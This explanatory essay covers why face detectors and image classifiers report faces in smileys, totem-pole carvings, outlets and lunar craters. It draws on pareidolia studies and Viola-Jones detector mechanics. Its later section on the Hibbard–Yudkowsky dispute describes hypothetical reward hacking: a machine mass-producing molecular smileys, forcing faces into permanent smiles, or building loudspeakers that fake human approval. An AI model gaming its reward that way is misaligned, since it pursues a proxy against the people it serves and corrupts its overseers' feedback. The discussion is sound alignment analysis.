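# Why image models read smiley faces, carvings and everyday objects as faces

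## Smiley faces, carved faces and accidental faces: what counts as a mistake

Image models take a picture and return information about what is in it, such as a box around a face, a category name or a sentence of description. Sometimes they report a face or a person where the picture shows only a drawing, a carving, a household object or random noise. People have a related experience, which psychologists call face pareidolia, when they see a face in a cloud or a coffee stain. The models' reports can have consequences because, as Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) point out in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, whether something is a person affects how a system handles privacy and safety.

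Someone who points at a smiley and calls it a face is right, so an image model isn't wrong to report a face merely because no living face was in front of the camera. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on what the picture shows and what the model's makers wanted it to find.

### Three objects, three questions

A smiley is a circle with two dots and a curved line, drawn to show a face. A totem pole figure is a being carved into a cedar trunk, with eyes and a mouth or beak, and its carver also meant to show a face. A North American electrical outlet has two slots above a rounded hole, which many people see as two eyes and an open mouth, but engineers put them there for the electrical contacts.

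Totem poles are monuments of Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest, among them the Haida, Tlingit and Tsimshian. According to Indigenous Foundations' *Totem Poles*, a reference page from the University of British Columbia, the poles combine stylised human, animal and supernatural forms, and most display a family's crests. Common crests include the wolf, eagle, grizzly bear, thunderbird, killer whale, frog and raven. In *Understanding Totem Poles*, the art historian Emily Moore (2025) explains that a crest stands for an animal or other being that a clan's ancestors encountered long ago and earned the right to use as a symbol. Many scholars therefore prefer the name "crest pole". The poles were never objects of worship. A face on a pole is deliberate, but it may well be a raven's or a bear's, and a viewer who does not know the crests could mistake it for a man's.

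The smiley and the carving are depicted faces, meaning that someone made them deliberately. The outlet has an illusory face, a face-like pattern in an object that contains no face. The difference is whether someone intended the face, and a photograph does not always show this. The front of a car may look like a face because a designer wanted it to, or the resemblance may be a side effect of where the headlights were placed. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected five thousand pictures of face-like objects for *Seeing Faces in Things*, and annotators judged only 47% of the faces accidental.

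Depending on the program, "face" can also mean a face of any kind, a human face, or a person who is actually there.

| Object | Is there a face? | Is it a human face? | Is a person present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley | Yes, a drawn one | No, a cartoon face | No |
| Totem-pole figure | Yes, a carved one | Only if the figure is human; many are animals or other crest beings | No |
| Electrical outlet | No, only a pattern that people see as one | No | No |

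An image model makes this kind of mistake when it answers yes to a question for which the table entry is no. For the smiley, "face" is correct and "a person is here" is false. For the pole figure, the entry in the middle column depends on the carving, so a scorer has to find out what the carver depicted before marking "human face" right or wrong.

Two entries in the table, the smiley and the outlet, are open to dispute. Nothing in the drawing of a smiley rules out calling it a very simplified human face. The table follows the more usual classification. Chen and colleagues, for instance, group emoji with cartoon characters and keep human faces separate, though several of the models they tested do not separate the two. The outlet is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the question is about the object or about what people see in it. The outlet has no face, but people looking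 at it would see one, so a program that reports a face there has correctly predicted human perception.

Somebody has to settle such questions before a program can learn the answers. Open Images, a public collection of about 9.2 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, records the answer in an extra field. According to its data format page, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*, each box around an object has a class name and an "IsDepiction" value, which is 1 for a cartoon or drawing of the object, 0 for a real physical instance and −1 if the answer is unknown. A drawing of a person can therefore have the same class name as a real person. A developer who trained a model on the class names alone would be teaching it that the two are the same thing.

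Even plain categories need this sort of decision. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) found in *The Open Images Dataset V4* that annotators in some parts of the world drew the box for "human hand" around the whole arm. To keep the boxes consistent, the team drew example boxes on two pictures for each of the 600 classes and showed them to the annotators before each session. The "right answer" used to judge a model is partly a convention of this kind.

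### Illusory faces in people and monkeys

People who see a face in an electrical outlet usually still know it is an outlet. In *Illusory faces, real bias*, Kreichman, Brook and colleagues (2026) describe face pareidolia as perceiving an object correctly while also having an illusory, face-like experience.

Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, asked whether seeing a face in an object starts as a quick reaction to visual features or as a slower, more deliberate reinterpretation. They used 96 photographs: 32 objects with an illusory face, 32 matched objects of the same kind without one, and 32 human faces. Twenty online raters scored how easily they could see a face in each, from 0 to 10. Human faces averaged 9.96, illusory faces 6.27 and the matched objects 0.70.

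The researchers also recorded other volunteers' brain activity while they looked at the photographs. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to follow changes from one millisecond to the next. The researchers could best tell illusory faces from matched objects about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which is also when the first peak came for real faces. That timing supports the quick reaction as the explanation. Real faces produced a second peak at about 260 milliseconds, but illusory faces did not; by then the brain's response to them resembled its response to ordinary objects. The researchers also used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where activity occurs. Of the four brain regions they examined, only the two that specialise in faces distinguished the illusory faces from the matched objects.

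Wardle and colleagues conclude that the brain has a broadly tuned face detector that responds quickly to real faces but also produces some false alarms, which later processing corrects. But people still see the face in the outlet well after the first quarter of a second, so the correction is incomplete, at least in experience. The early signal may therefore explain how the illusion starts but not why it lasts.

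People see faces in objects mostly because of how the parts are arranged. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) cut pictures of illusory faces into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed the layout. Average ratings fell from 7.23 to 1.84 on the same 0-to-10 scale. Some of the remaining score came from viewers who mentally reassembled the pieces. Viewers who said they never did this gave the shuffled pictures 0.91, close to the 0.65 they gave ordinary objects. Turning a picture upside down has a similar effect. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* (2024) used inversion as a control because it severely impedes the illusion without changing the amount of information in the picture.

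Rhesus monkeys react to illusory faces too. In *Face pareidolia in the rhesus monkey*, Taubert, Wardle and colleagues (2017) showed that the animals looked longer at objects in which people see a face than at similar objects in which people do not. Discover reported that there were five monkeys, which saw 45 photographs in every possible pairing. The monkeys also scanned the illusory features much as they scan a real face. Taubert and colleagues argued that humans share a face-detection mechanism with other species, and took the results as evidence against the idea that people see faces in things because they grow up with cartoons and talking objects.

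It is less clear that the monkeys see a face. Sharma and colleagues recorded from face-selective sites in the brains of eight macaques, where cells respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These cells also responded more strongly to pictures with illusory faces than to matched pictures without them. When the researchers showed only the quarters that contained the "eyes", which on their own are just knobs or holes, 75 to 78% of this difference in response remained. In human ratings of the same quarters, about 15% of the difference remained. *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* (2024), by another group, claims a causal link between face-selective cells and pareidolia, after an experiment in which monkeys received a drug that suppresses activity in this part of the brain. Both findings can be true, since cells that respond to round,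 eye-like parts could steer a monkey's gaze without giving it the impression of a face. An image model that responds more strongly to face-like pictures may likewise be responding to something other than the face.

### What image models return

"The model saw a face" can describe different outputs. In *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015) distinguish classification, which determines whether an image contains an object of some class, from detection, which locates the object in the image.

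A face detector returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates and a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1. Given a photograph of an outlet, it may return an empty list, meaning "no face", or a box around the slots with a score of, say, 0.3.

A classifier assigns the whole image a category from a list its makers fixed in advance, usually with a score for every category. It does not report where anything is in the image. If the image shows an electrical outlet and the list has no entry for outlets or for "none of these", a classifier that must pick one category will pick a wrong one.

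Vision-language models learn from images together with text, and there are two main types. One type, of which CLIP is the best-known example, measures how well an image matches each of several descriptions written by the user, who then takes the closest match. The other type generates a written answer to the user's question about an image. With both types, the user's wording is part of the input. So when a model answers "human" to a question about what kind of face a photograph shows, that is different evidence from a detector drawing a box on the same photograph.

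A false positive is a report that the target is present when it is not. A miss is a failure to report a target that is present. The user of a detector sets the balance between these errors by choosing a threshold, the score above which a box counts as a report. The outlet in the example above is reported as a face at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. With a lower threshold, the detector will usually also find some real faces that are small or badly lit. Kuznetsova and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when a classifier proposed labels for part of their collection, and then had people check the proposals.

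More yes answers do not necessarily mean better perception. When Kreichman and colleagues gave 231 young adults a surprise memory test, participants were more likely to say they had seen a picture before if it contained an illusory face, even when the picture was new to them. They were not consistently better at telling old pictures from new ones. An image model can have the same bias towards yes, and one that answers "human" to every image will be right about every human. Researchers therefore use control images, with the feature under study removed, to check whether the answer changes.

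Developers give a model many example images, often with labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The training distribution is the range of images the examples come from, including how often each kind of thing appears. For a model trained on Open Images, the distribution reflects what Flickr users had photographed and shared under an open licence by November 2015. According to Cai and colleagues, recognition algorithms are usually based on the assumption that later images come from the same distribution as the training images.

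An out-of-distribution input differs from the examples a model was trained on, as a cedar carving does for a detector trained only on photographs of people. People cope well with such differences. Cai and colleagues note that people recognise a horse whether it is photographed, painted or carved in wood, and a train whether it appears in a colour photograph, in the blurred shapes of a Turner painting or as a silhouette on a British road sign. These pictures of trains share almost no surface detail. A program that has learned how trains look in photographs can use those features to recognise a train in another photograph, but a train can be recognisable without them.

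A spurious cue is a feature that accompanied the correct label in training but does not make that label true. Suppose that two dark spots above a bar nearly always belonged to a person in the training photographs. A program could then score well by treating that arrangement as proof of a person, but it would mistake the outlet and the smiley for people. If the task is instead to find faces of any kind, the arrangement is not a spurious cue for the smiley, because the smiley's face consists only of two dots and a curve. A program might also make the opposite mistake by relying on skin texture and ignoring the arrangement. It would then miss the smiley and still report a face in a portrait that someone had cut up and shuffled.

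## Early face detectors and their false faces

The face detectors of the 1990s and 2000s relied on cues not much richer than two dark spots above a bar. They typically classified small greyscale patches of a picture as face or non-face by their pattern of light and dark. Many other things have similar patterns, and much of the engineering went into rejecting those without missing real faces.

### Scanning a picture window by window

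To find faces anywhere in a picture, a program slides a square window across it and runs a face classifier at every position. It then enlarges the window and scans again. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a detector whose smallest window was 24 pixels wide. On a picture of 384 by 288 pixels, it used 12 window sizes, each 1.25 times as wide as the one before, so the largest was about 280 pixels wide.

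Almost none of the windows a detector checks contain a face. Viola and Jones, in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, estimate that a typical image has about 50,000 windows and at most a few dozen faces. A larger photograph can have a million windows. The expected number of false faces is the number of windows multiplied by the error rate, so in a photograph of that size, a detector that wrongly accepts one window in a million will report about one false face, while one that wrongly accepts one in a thousand will report about a thousand.

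An early version of the Viola-Jones detector found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one in 14,084 non-face windows. In a picture with 50,000 windows, that rate produces three or four false faces. Viola and Jones judged that a practical detector needed a rate closer to one in a million, or about one false face in every twenty pictures of that size. The actual number of false boxes is somewhat lower than these rates suggest, because a face-like patch usually triggers several overlapping windows, which the program merges into one box.

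### Retraining on false detections

A developer can collect examples of faces, but "not a face" covers everything else, and a random patch of sky is of little use for training a classifier. In *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (1998), Rowley, Baluja and Kanade dealt with this by training their network on its own mistakes. They first trained it on faces and an initial set of non-faces, then ran it on pictures of scenery that contained no faces, so any face it reported was false. They added some of these false detections to the non-face examples, retrained the network and repeated the process.

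Engineers now call such examples hard negatives. They focus training on what the current version mistakes for faces. But a mistake can only enter the training set if something in the scenery images causes it, so a collection without photographs of the moon will not supply any lunar craters.

### The Viola-Jones detector

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) presented a detector about as accurate as the best earlier ones and roughly 15 times as fast as Rowley's. It processed 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

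The detector's basic measurement is a rectangle feature. The program adds up the brightness of the pixels in one rectangle and subtracts the total for an adjacent rectangle of the same size. Other features compare a central rectangle with the two beside it, or one diagonal pair with another. A window of 576 pixels has about 160,000 possible features across all positions, sizes and shapes.

Adding up the pixels separately for each rectangle would be slow, so the program first builds a table called the integral image. Each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of a point. To get the total for any rectangle, the program takes the entry at its bottom-right corner, subtracts the entries at the top-right and bottom-left, and adds back the one at the top-left, because the two subtractions removed that area twice. This takes four look-ups whatever the rectangle's size, so the program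 can look for bigger faces by enlarging the features instead of repeatedly shrinking the picture.

AdaBoost, a boosting method, picks out the useful features during training. It uses simple rules that each compare one feature with a threshold, such as "accept the window if this band is darker than that one by at least a set amount". No single rule is reliable. The rules it chose early were wrong on 10 to 30% of the training examples, and later ones on 40 to 50%.

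In each round, AdaBoost selects the rule with the lowest error, ε, counting each example according to its current weight. It then multiplies the weights of the examples that the rule got right by ε/(1 − ε). This factor is below 1 for any rule better than chance, so the examples the rule got wrong count for more in the next round. The finished classifier gives each rule a weight of log((1 − ε)/ε) and accepts a window if the rules that vote for it hold at least half of the total weight. With natural logarithms, a rule with 10% error has a weight of about 2.2 and a rule with 40% error about 0.4.

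The first feature AdaBoost selected compares the eye region with the upper cheeks, since the eyes are often darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose, which is usually brighter.

Viola and Jones then arranged their classifiers in a cascade, a series of stages in which the program dropped a window as soon as it failed one. In the 2004 version, the first stage had only two features and let through nearly all faces and about half of everything else. The full cascade had 38 stages and 6,060 features, but on average the program needed only eight features to reject a window.

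OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, made detectors of this type widely available, along with a tool for training new ones. Machine Learning Mastery's *Training a Haar Cascade Object Detector in OpenCV* reproduces the tool's default settings: 20 stages, each of which must keep at least 99.5% of the faces and at most 50% of the non-faces that reach it. OpenCV's *Cascade Classifier Training* estimates the rates for the whole cascade by raising each single-stage rate to the power of the number of stages. By this estimate, a cascade that just meets these limits would keep about 90.5% of faces (0.995²⁰) and slightly less than one in a million non-faces (0.5²⁰).

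| Stages passed | Faces left, out of 1,000 | Non-face windows left, out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 975 | 31,250 |
| 10 | 951 | 977 |
| 15 | 928 | 31 |
| 20 | 905 | 1 |

A stage can wrongly accept half of the non-faces because later stages will reject most of them, but no later stage can recover a face that has been rejected. If each of the twenty stages kept only 95% of faces, about 36% would remain at the end.

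Viola and Jones also trained each later stage on hard negatives, which are windows without faces that the earlier stages had mistaken for faces. They ran the existing stages over 9,500 pictures without faces, containing about 350 million windows, and trained the next stage on up to 6,000 of the false positives. Each stage therefore has a harder job than the one before, and later stages need more features. A false positive rate of "one in a million" thus describes a detector's performance on a particular collection of pictures, and the rate could be much higher on a surface full of round shadows.

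### How craters, carvings and cloth can pass

A rectangle feature measures only the difference in total brightness between areas of an image. Two eye sockets above a pair of cheeks can therefore produce the same number as two shadowed craters above sunlit ground, or two dark folds above smooth fabric. A carved face with deep-set eyes, such as one on a totem pole, should be able to produce it too, although this is an inference from how the features work, not a result from testing them on totem poles.

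Viola and Jones rescaled every image window to the same overall contrast so that dimly lit faces would resemble well-lit ones. As a side effect, this can give a faint stain on a plain cloth as much contrast as a real face.

A false face has to pass every stage of the detector, not just match the eye-and-cheek feature. About half of all non-face windows pass the two-feature first stage, and nearly all of those fail later, but the scan covers so many windows that a few pass every stage. The detector also seems to have relied heavily on the eyes, since it usually missed faces whose eyes were covered but usually still worked when only the mouth was hidden.

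Viola and Jones measured the trade-off between misses and false faces on a standard test set of 130 pictures with 507 labelled faces. Their detector scanned 75,081,800 windows across the set. At a strict setting, it found 76.1% of the faces and reported 10 false ones. Allowing 78 false faces, about one per million windows, raised detection to 92.1%. Allowing 422 raised it only to 94.1%, which added about ten real faces and 344 false ones.

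Viola and Jones got better results by combining three detectors, trained on different initial non-faces, and keeping only the boxes on which at least two agreed. With 10 false faces, the detection rate rose from 76.1% to 81.1%. They called the improvement modest and attributed this to correlated errors, meaning that something that misled one detector was more likely than chance to mislead another.

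Even this test set did not settle what counted as a face. Five of its pictures contained line-drawn faces, which its labels marked as faces to find. Another team, Roth, Yang and Ahuja, left those five pictures out when they tested their own detector, so their evaluation did not score it on drawn faces.

### The face near the Moon's south pole

The "Face on Mars", a landform that some people took for an ancient monument, had inspired years of speculation. In *A Face-like Structure Detection on Planet and Satellite Surfaces using Image Processing* (2013), Kurihara, Takasu and colleagues, a team in Tokyo, deliberately set out to find face-like landforms. They wanted to show that these are common enough for a computer to find, and so to discourage occult explanations.

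They had started in 2010 by running a Viola-Jones-type detector from OpenCV on satellite pictures of the Earth. Landforms look somewhat different from human faces, so they trained the detector on simplified drawings of faces. It found face-like clouds, which they counted as false positives because they were looking for landforms, and many patches in which people could see no face.

The team entered the new project in a NASA competition. They ran three detectors in parallel: OpenCV's, one made for anime faces, and one that used another kind of brightness feature. The search covered 11.8 billion pixels, most of them from Mars and 533,491,975 from the Moon. Near the lunar south pole, the detectors found an arrangement of craters and shadows that the team compared to a "Grey alien", a large-eyed figure from science fiction.

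A few striking faces are to be expected in a search this large. A detector that examined only one window for each lunar pixel, at a single size, and wrongly accepted one in a million would report more than 500 faces on the Moon. Kurihara and colleagues did not publish error rates for their detectors, so the real figure could be quite different.

The lighting probably also helped. The team found many face-like structures near the poles and attributed this to the low sun, which leaves the insides of craters mostly dark. Dark hollows beside sunlit ground give the kind of contrast that the eye-and-cheek feature measures. The team did not report which of the three detectors found this face, so we don't know whether that feature played a part.

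Kurihara and colleagues were looking for landforms that resemble faces, so the lunar face was a success for them rather than a false positive. The result also depended on human judgment, because the team chose which detections to publish. They planned a website where visitors would vote on the candidates, which suggests that many of the automatic results still needed sorting.

### Do detectors and people see the same false faces?

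By the mid-2010s developers were moving from rectangle features to convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from the training pictures. RetinaFace, the detector that Hamilton and colleagues used, is a later example. Mallick (2025) lists the older detectors among the parts that OpenCV 5 moves out of the main library, with advice to use deep learning instead.

Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018) compared the two generations of face detector in *Understanding Fake Faces*. They ran a Viola-Jones detector and a convolutional one on large public collections of pictures. To find the false faces, they used a segmentation program, which assigns every pixel to a category, and discarded any detected box with pixels labelled as human. This left 26,006 false faces from Viola-Jones and 77,885 from the convolutional detector. Some may have been statues or dolls, if the program did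 not label those as human. The team also gathered 1,313 pictures of objects in which people see a face.

Most of the detectors' false faces did not look like faces to the researchers, and the detectors mostly ignored the objects that people see as faces:

| Detector | Real faces | Objects with an illusory face | Pictures without faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viola-Jones | 87.4% | 1.06% | 0.838% |
| Convolutional | 86.6% | 7.09% | 1.83% |

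Viola-Jones responded to about 14 pictures in one of the last two columns and 11 in the other, which is no real difference. Natsume and colleagues concluded that neither detector treats illusory faces as similar to real ones. That conclusion seems too strong for the convolutional detector, which responded to about 93 of the illusory faces and only 24 of the ordinary pictures. But the two sets of pictures aren't closely matched, because the team cropped the illusory faces tightly around the eyes and mouth, while the ordinary pictures came from a collection of scenes.

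In a second experiment, the researchers trained a new classifier to separate false faces from other objects, then tested it on real faces, which it had never seen. It recognised 99.7% of them after training on the Viola-Jones false faces and 99.9% after training on the convolutional detector's. The researchers took this as evidence that the false faces share features with real faces, even if people cannot see the resemblance. But the classifier may just have learned to reproduce the detectors' decisions, because the "other objects" were pictures that the detectors had rejected and the real faces in the test were ones that the convolutional detector had found. Training on illusory faces gave a lower figure, 82.9%, but used only 1,050 pictures, compared with 20,800 for each of the other sets.

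Natsume and colleagues trained image generators on face detectors' mistakes and on illusory faces. The generators trained on the mistakes produced blurry eyes and mouths inside the outline of a head. The one trained on illusory faces produced clearer eyes and mouths but no outline. The researchers inferred that people concentrate on the eyes and mouth, while detectors also use the outline of the head.

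The team may be right about the detectors. Viola and Jones got slightly worse results with tighter crops and supposed that the chin, cheeks and hairline had been helping. The team's conclusion about people is much weaker, because they tested no human viewers and their cropping could have produced the same result. They cut each illusory face to a square only twice as wide as the distance between its eyes, with the eyes always in the same place. This would make the eyes easy for a generator to learn and remove most of the outline before training.

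## The dispute over teaching a machine from smiling faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed that developers build powerful machines that get their goals from what they recognise as happy faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. That mistake would matter more than a face detector drawing a box around a lunar crater, because a person can look at the box and discard it. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about imaginary machines, but the same problem arises for any image model trained only on photographs and then given a drawing.

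### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) considered how to keep people safe from machines more intelligent than themselves. He wanted to design the machines' motives so that they would want people to be happy. He preferred this to giving them laws, as the novelist Isaac Asimov did with his fictional robots, because he thought Asimov's laws were too ambiguous.

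He proposed that developers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then build that ability permanently into a more intelligent machine as the source of its rewards. That machine would learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Signs of happiness would count as reward and signs of unhappiness as penalty. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness.

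Hibbard saw that a careless choice of reward could be dangerous. In *What is This Thing Called Love?*, an outline for a talk, he specified that the machine should not use a single figure for average happiness and should get no reward for killing unhappy people, whose deaths would raise the average.

### The smiley-face objection

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. If its recogniser counted these pictures as smiles, the machine could get reward much more easily by making them than by making people happy. Yudkowsky said he picked Hibbard's text because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, although Hibbard had introduced it as a column summarising a book draft.

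The chapter supported the objection with a story about tanks, which Yudkowsky told in more detail in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. US Army researchers supposedly took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and warned that it might not be true. The story still illustrates how a network can pass a test on new photographs by relying on a spurious cue, as long as those photographs contain the same cue.

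In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that he had never proposed using the kind of network in the story. He also thought Yudkowsky had assumed an absurdly bad recogniser. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person, and it would "certainly not be fooled" by the tiny pictures.

Ten days later, Hibbard expanded his argument. He wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario was inconsistent because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley from a human being. People disagree about some borderline cases, but almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human, and people rely on such shared classifications to understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn them too if it were rewarded for agreeing with people's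 classifications. In this version of his argument, the reward gives the machine a reason to use its accuracy in the way people would want.

### How Hibbard changed the plan

The reward for agreement came from a revision Hibbard had published in 2004, in which the machine would never stop learning to recognise people and their happiness. One set of learning processes would handle recognition and earn rewards when the people the machine currently recognised agreed with its judgments. Another set would learn behaviour and earn rewards when those people were happy.

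In 2006 Hibbard withdrew the idea of fixing the recogniser permanently. He was not sure that it would inevitably lead to disaster, but said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. He had also begun to treat the problem as partly political, and in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) he called for a broad movement in favour of regulating the motives of intelligent machines.

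The revision deals with part of the objection. People can tell the machine that something new, such as a molecular smiley, does not count, which they could not do with a recogniser frozen years earlier. Yudkowsky (2006) nevertheless replied by email that he saw no relevant difference between the plans. He argued that a weak machine could not make molecular smileys, so nobody would have a reason to correct it about them. Once it was powerful enough to make them, the reward from an enormous number of smileys would outweigh people's frowns. In a later email, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the reward for agreement. The machine might build tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and count them as people agreeing.

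The revised plan seems open to this objection, because the machine's own recogniser determines whose agreement counts. If it accepted a loudspeaker as a person, the loudspeaker's approval would reinforce the mistake. But a recogniser that identified people correctly from the start would keep getting corrections from them. The plan's success would depend on how good the early training was and on whether people caught the errors before the machine could produce its own approval.

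### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Yudkowsky conceded that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling person, and added that an ordinary neural network could too. A program can tell that two image files differ just by comparing their pixels. But a developer also needs the machine to put the right pictures in the group called "smile", and the pixels alone do not determine which pictures belong there.

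*Magical Categories* describes a small imaginary training set in which three smiles are labeled positive and eight other images (frowns, cats, a boat and a car) are labeled negative. The machine later encounters a new smile, two molecular smileys and various other things. A classification that groups the smileys with the smiles fits the training labels exactly as well as one that doesn't.

Two rules illustrate the problem. Rule A accepts any picture of a living person smiling, and Rule B accepts any picture with two dark spots above an upturned curve. Suppose a developer trains a model on clear, front-facing photographs of people and photographs of boats.

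| Picture | Label in training | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning people | No | No | No |
| Boats | No | No | No |
| Smiley | None | No | Yes |
| *Mona Lisa* | None | No | Yes |

Both rules fit every training photograph, so a developer who tested the model on more photographs of the same kinds would measure 100% accuracy whichever rule it had learned. The rules give different results only for the smiley and the painting, which the developer never used.

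The developer could eliminate Rule B by adding smileys to the training set with the label "no". But that would still allow a Rule C, which accepts the same arrangement of spots and curve if the area around it has the colour and shading of skin. Rule C correctly rejects the smiley but wrongly accepts the *Mona Lisa*. It would probably also accept a very realistic sculpture of a human face, another of Yudkowsky's examples. Adding paintings and sculptures would help, but the developer can only add cases that somebody has thought of.

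Some cases do not exist yet when people write the labels. Yudkowsky pointed out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it would be murder to turn off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so people labelling the pictures would not have considered such cases.

There are also far too many possible rules for labels to narrow them down to one. If each of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 picture is either black or white, there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. A rule assigns yes or no to each picture, so there are 2ᴺ possible rules. Each new labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, because half give the wrong answer for it. After k different labelled pictures, 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ rules still fit, which is an enormous number for any realistic k.

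A learning program, however, has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to settle on some kinds of rule before others, so it does not choose among these rules at random. Yudkowsky wrote that learning from labelled examples is almost entirely a matter of this bias. The count therefore proves that the labels alone don't determine which rule the program learns, but it doesn't prove that the program will learn a bad one, because its bias may suit the task. Developers have to test whether it does. The Viola-Jones detector's training procedure, for example, selected contrasts between eyes and cheeks that a crater can also produce.

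Developers do not always want Rule A. Yudkowsky observed that someone classifying artworks might say the *Mona Lisa* was obviously smiling, even though it is only paint, and Rule A would be wrong for that job. Hibbard could appeal to a clear consensus that a smiley is not a human, but there is no such consensus that a smiley is not smiling. People's answers depend on what they want the category for, and a photograph labelled "smile" does not record that.

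### When the definition of a smile is perfect

Yudkowsky argued that even a perfect definition of a smile would not make the 2001 plan safe. Suppose the recogniser accepted every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and rejected everything else. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligent machine could get far more by forcing a human face into a permanent smile and making copies of it. The machine might accurately represent that nobody was happy, but it would still be rewarded for the smiles.

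In this argument, the recogniser makes no mistakes. The danger arises because the plan rewards smiles instead of happiness, and a powerful system maximises its reward. The toy rules illustrate a different problem, which is that a system could still learn the wrong rule when every training label is correct. Hibbard's claim about accuracy concerns whether a system can tell a smiley from a person, and Yudkowsky accepted that it could. The evidence people have since drawn from language models and image generators is more relevant to some of these questions than to others.

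Readers returned to *Magical Categories* after language models, which learn from large amounts of text, became common. One critic asked such a model about the molecular smiley and reported that it answered correctly. The critic concluded that simple words like "smile" do carry the meaning that Yudkowsky had thought so hard to convey, and that counting possible rules had made him too pessimistic about learning. Another reader noted that the essay had treated learning chess from won and lost games as a naive hope, and that neural networks now play chess.

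A defender of the essay replied that developers train language models to give answers people rate highly. A system that pursued only high ratings would also give the expected answer, so the answer cannot show what the system is pursuing. The critic's supporters responded that the model could not earn those ratings without learning what people mean by making someone smile.

Both points can be right. One informal question is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can classify a described case as people would, which is more than telling two pictures apart. It does not show what would happen if a system searched for whatever earned the highest rating. A model questioned in words also learns from the question that the object is a molecular smiley, whereas an image model has to work this out from pixels.

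### A typical face and the highest-scoring face

Yudkowsky had also argued that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet programs trained on photographs of faces do not leave out the nose. She found almost no blatantly misshapen faces on a website of computer-generated portraits, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She suggested that a machine that learned values from many examples might also get them nearly right, and that this might be good enough.

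People discussing her essay argued over what such a program would produce if asked for the most face-like thing possible. The request has two meanings, which can lead to very different pictures.

One meaning is the generator's most probable face. A generator of this type turns a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, into a picture. Setting every number to zero selects the point where the curve is highest. One participant did this with StyleGAN2-ADA, one such generator, and got an ordinary human face.

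The other meaning is the picture x, out of all possible pictures, that gets the highest score s(x) from a face classifier. A maximiser searches for this picture using only the score, so the result need not resemble any training photograph.

The Viola-Jones detector's comparison of eye and cheek brightness is a simple example. Suppose a face score is the average brightness of the cheek area minus that of the eye area, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. A real face might score 60. A black band above a white band gets the highest possible score, 255, without a nose, a mouth or a head. A modern classifier combines far more features, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out what its highest-scoring pictures look like.

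Grace's critics thought that the highest-scoring picture was the relevant one. In their view, the purpose of teaching a machine human values is to let it choose the best future by those values, which means searching for whatever gets the highest learned score. One critic made the comparison that a person who wants an excellent essay does not want the one a language model rates most probable, which might be a single word. Her defenders answered that she had claimed that learned models leave out nothing important, which realistic generated faces support, and not that face classifiers would remain reliable under such a search.

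Some image generators combine the two approaches. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise step by step, and a classifier's score can steer it towards a face while the diffusion model's earlier training keeps the result close to normal pictures. One participant suggested that a machine could plan in a similar way, looking for good outcomes among realistic ones. A critic replied that this works for faces because the generator was trained on so many of them. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on pictures without any faces and then steered by a face classifier would probably produce weird, nightmarish faces, but did not report having tried this. If the prediction is right, a machine that planned this way might have trouble with good futures unlike anything in its training data.

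Grace also doubted that advanced systems would necessarily maximise anything. A program could reliably tidy a house, for example, without searching for new and strange ways to make it tidier. A machine trained under Hibbard's plan might acquire habits that usually please people and never look for an easier way to produce smiles. The galaxy would fill with smileys only if the recogniser classified them as smiling faces and the machine searched hard enough to find them.

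## Why image classifiers give confident answers to unfamiliar images

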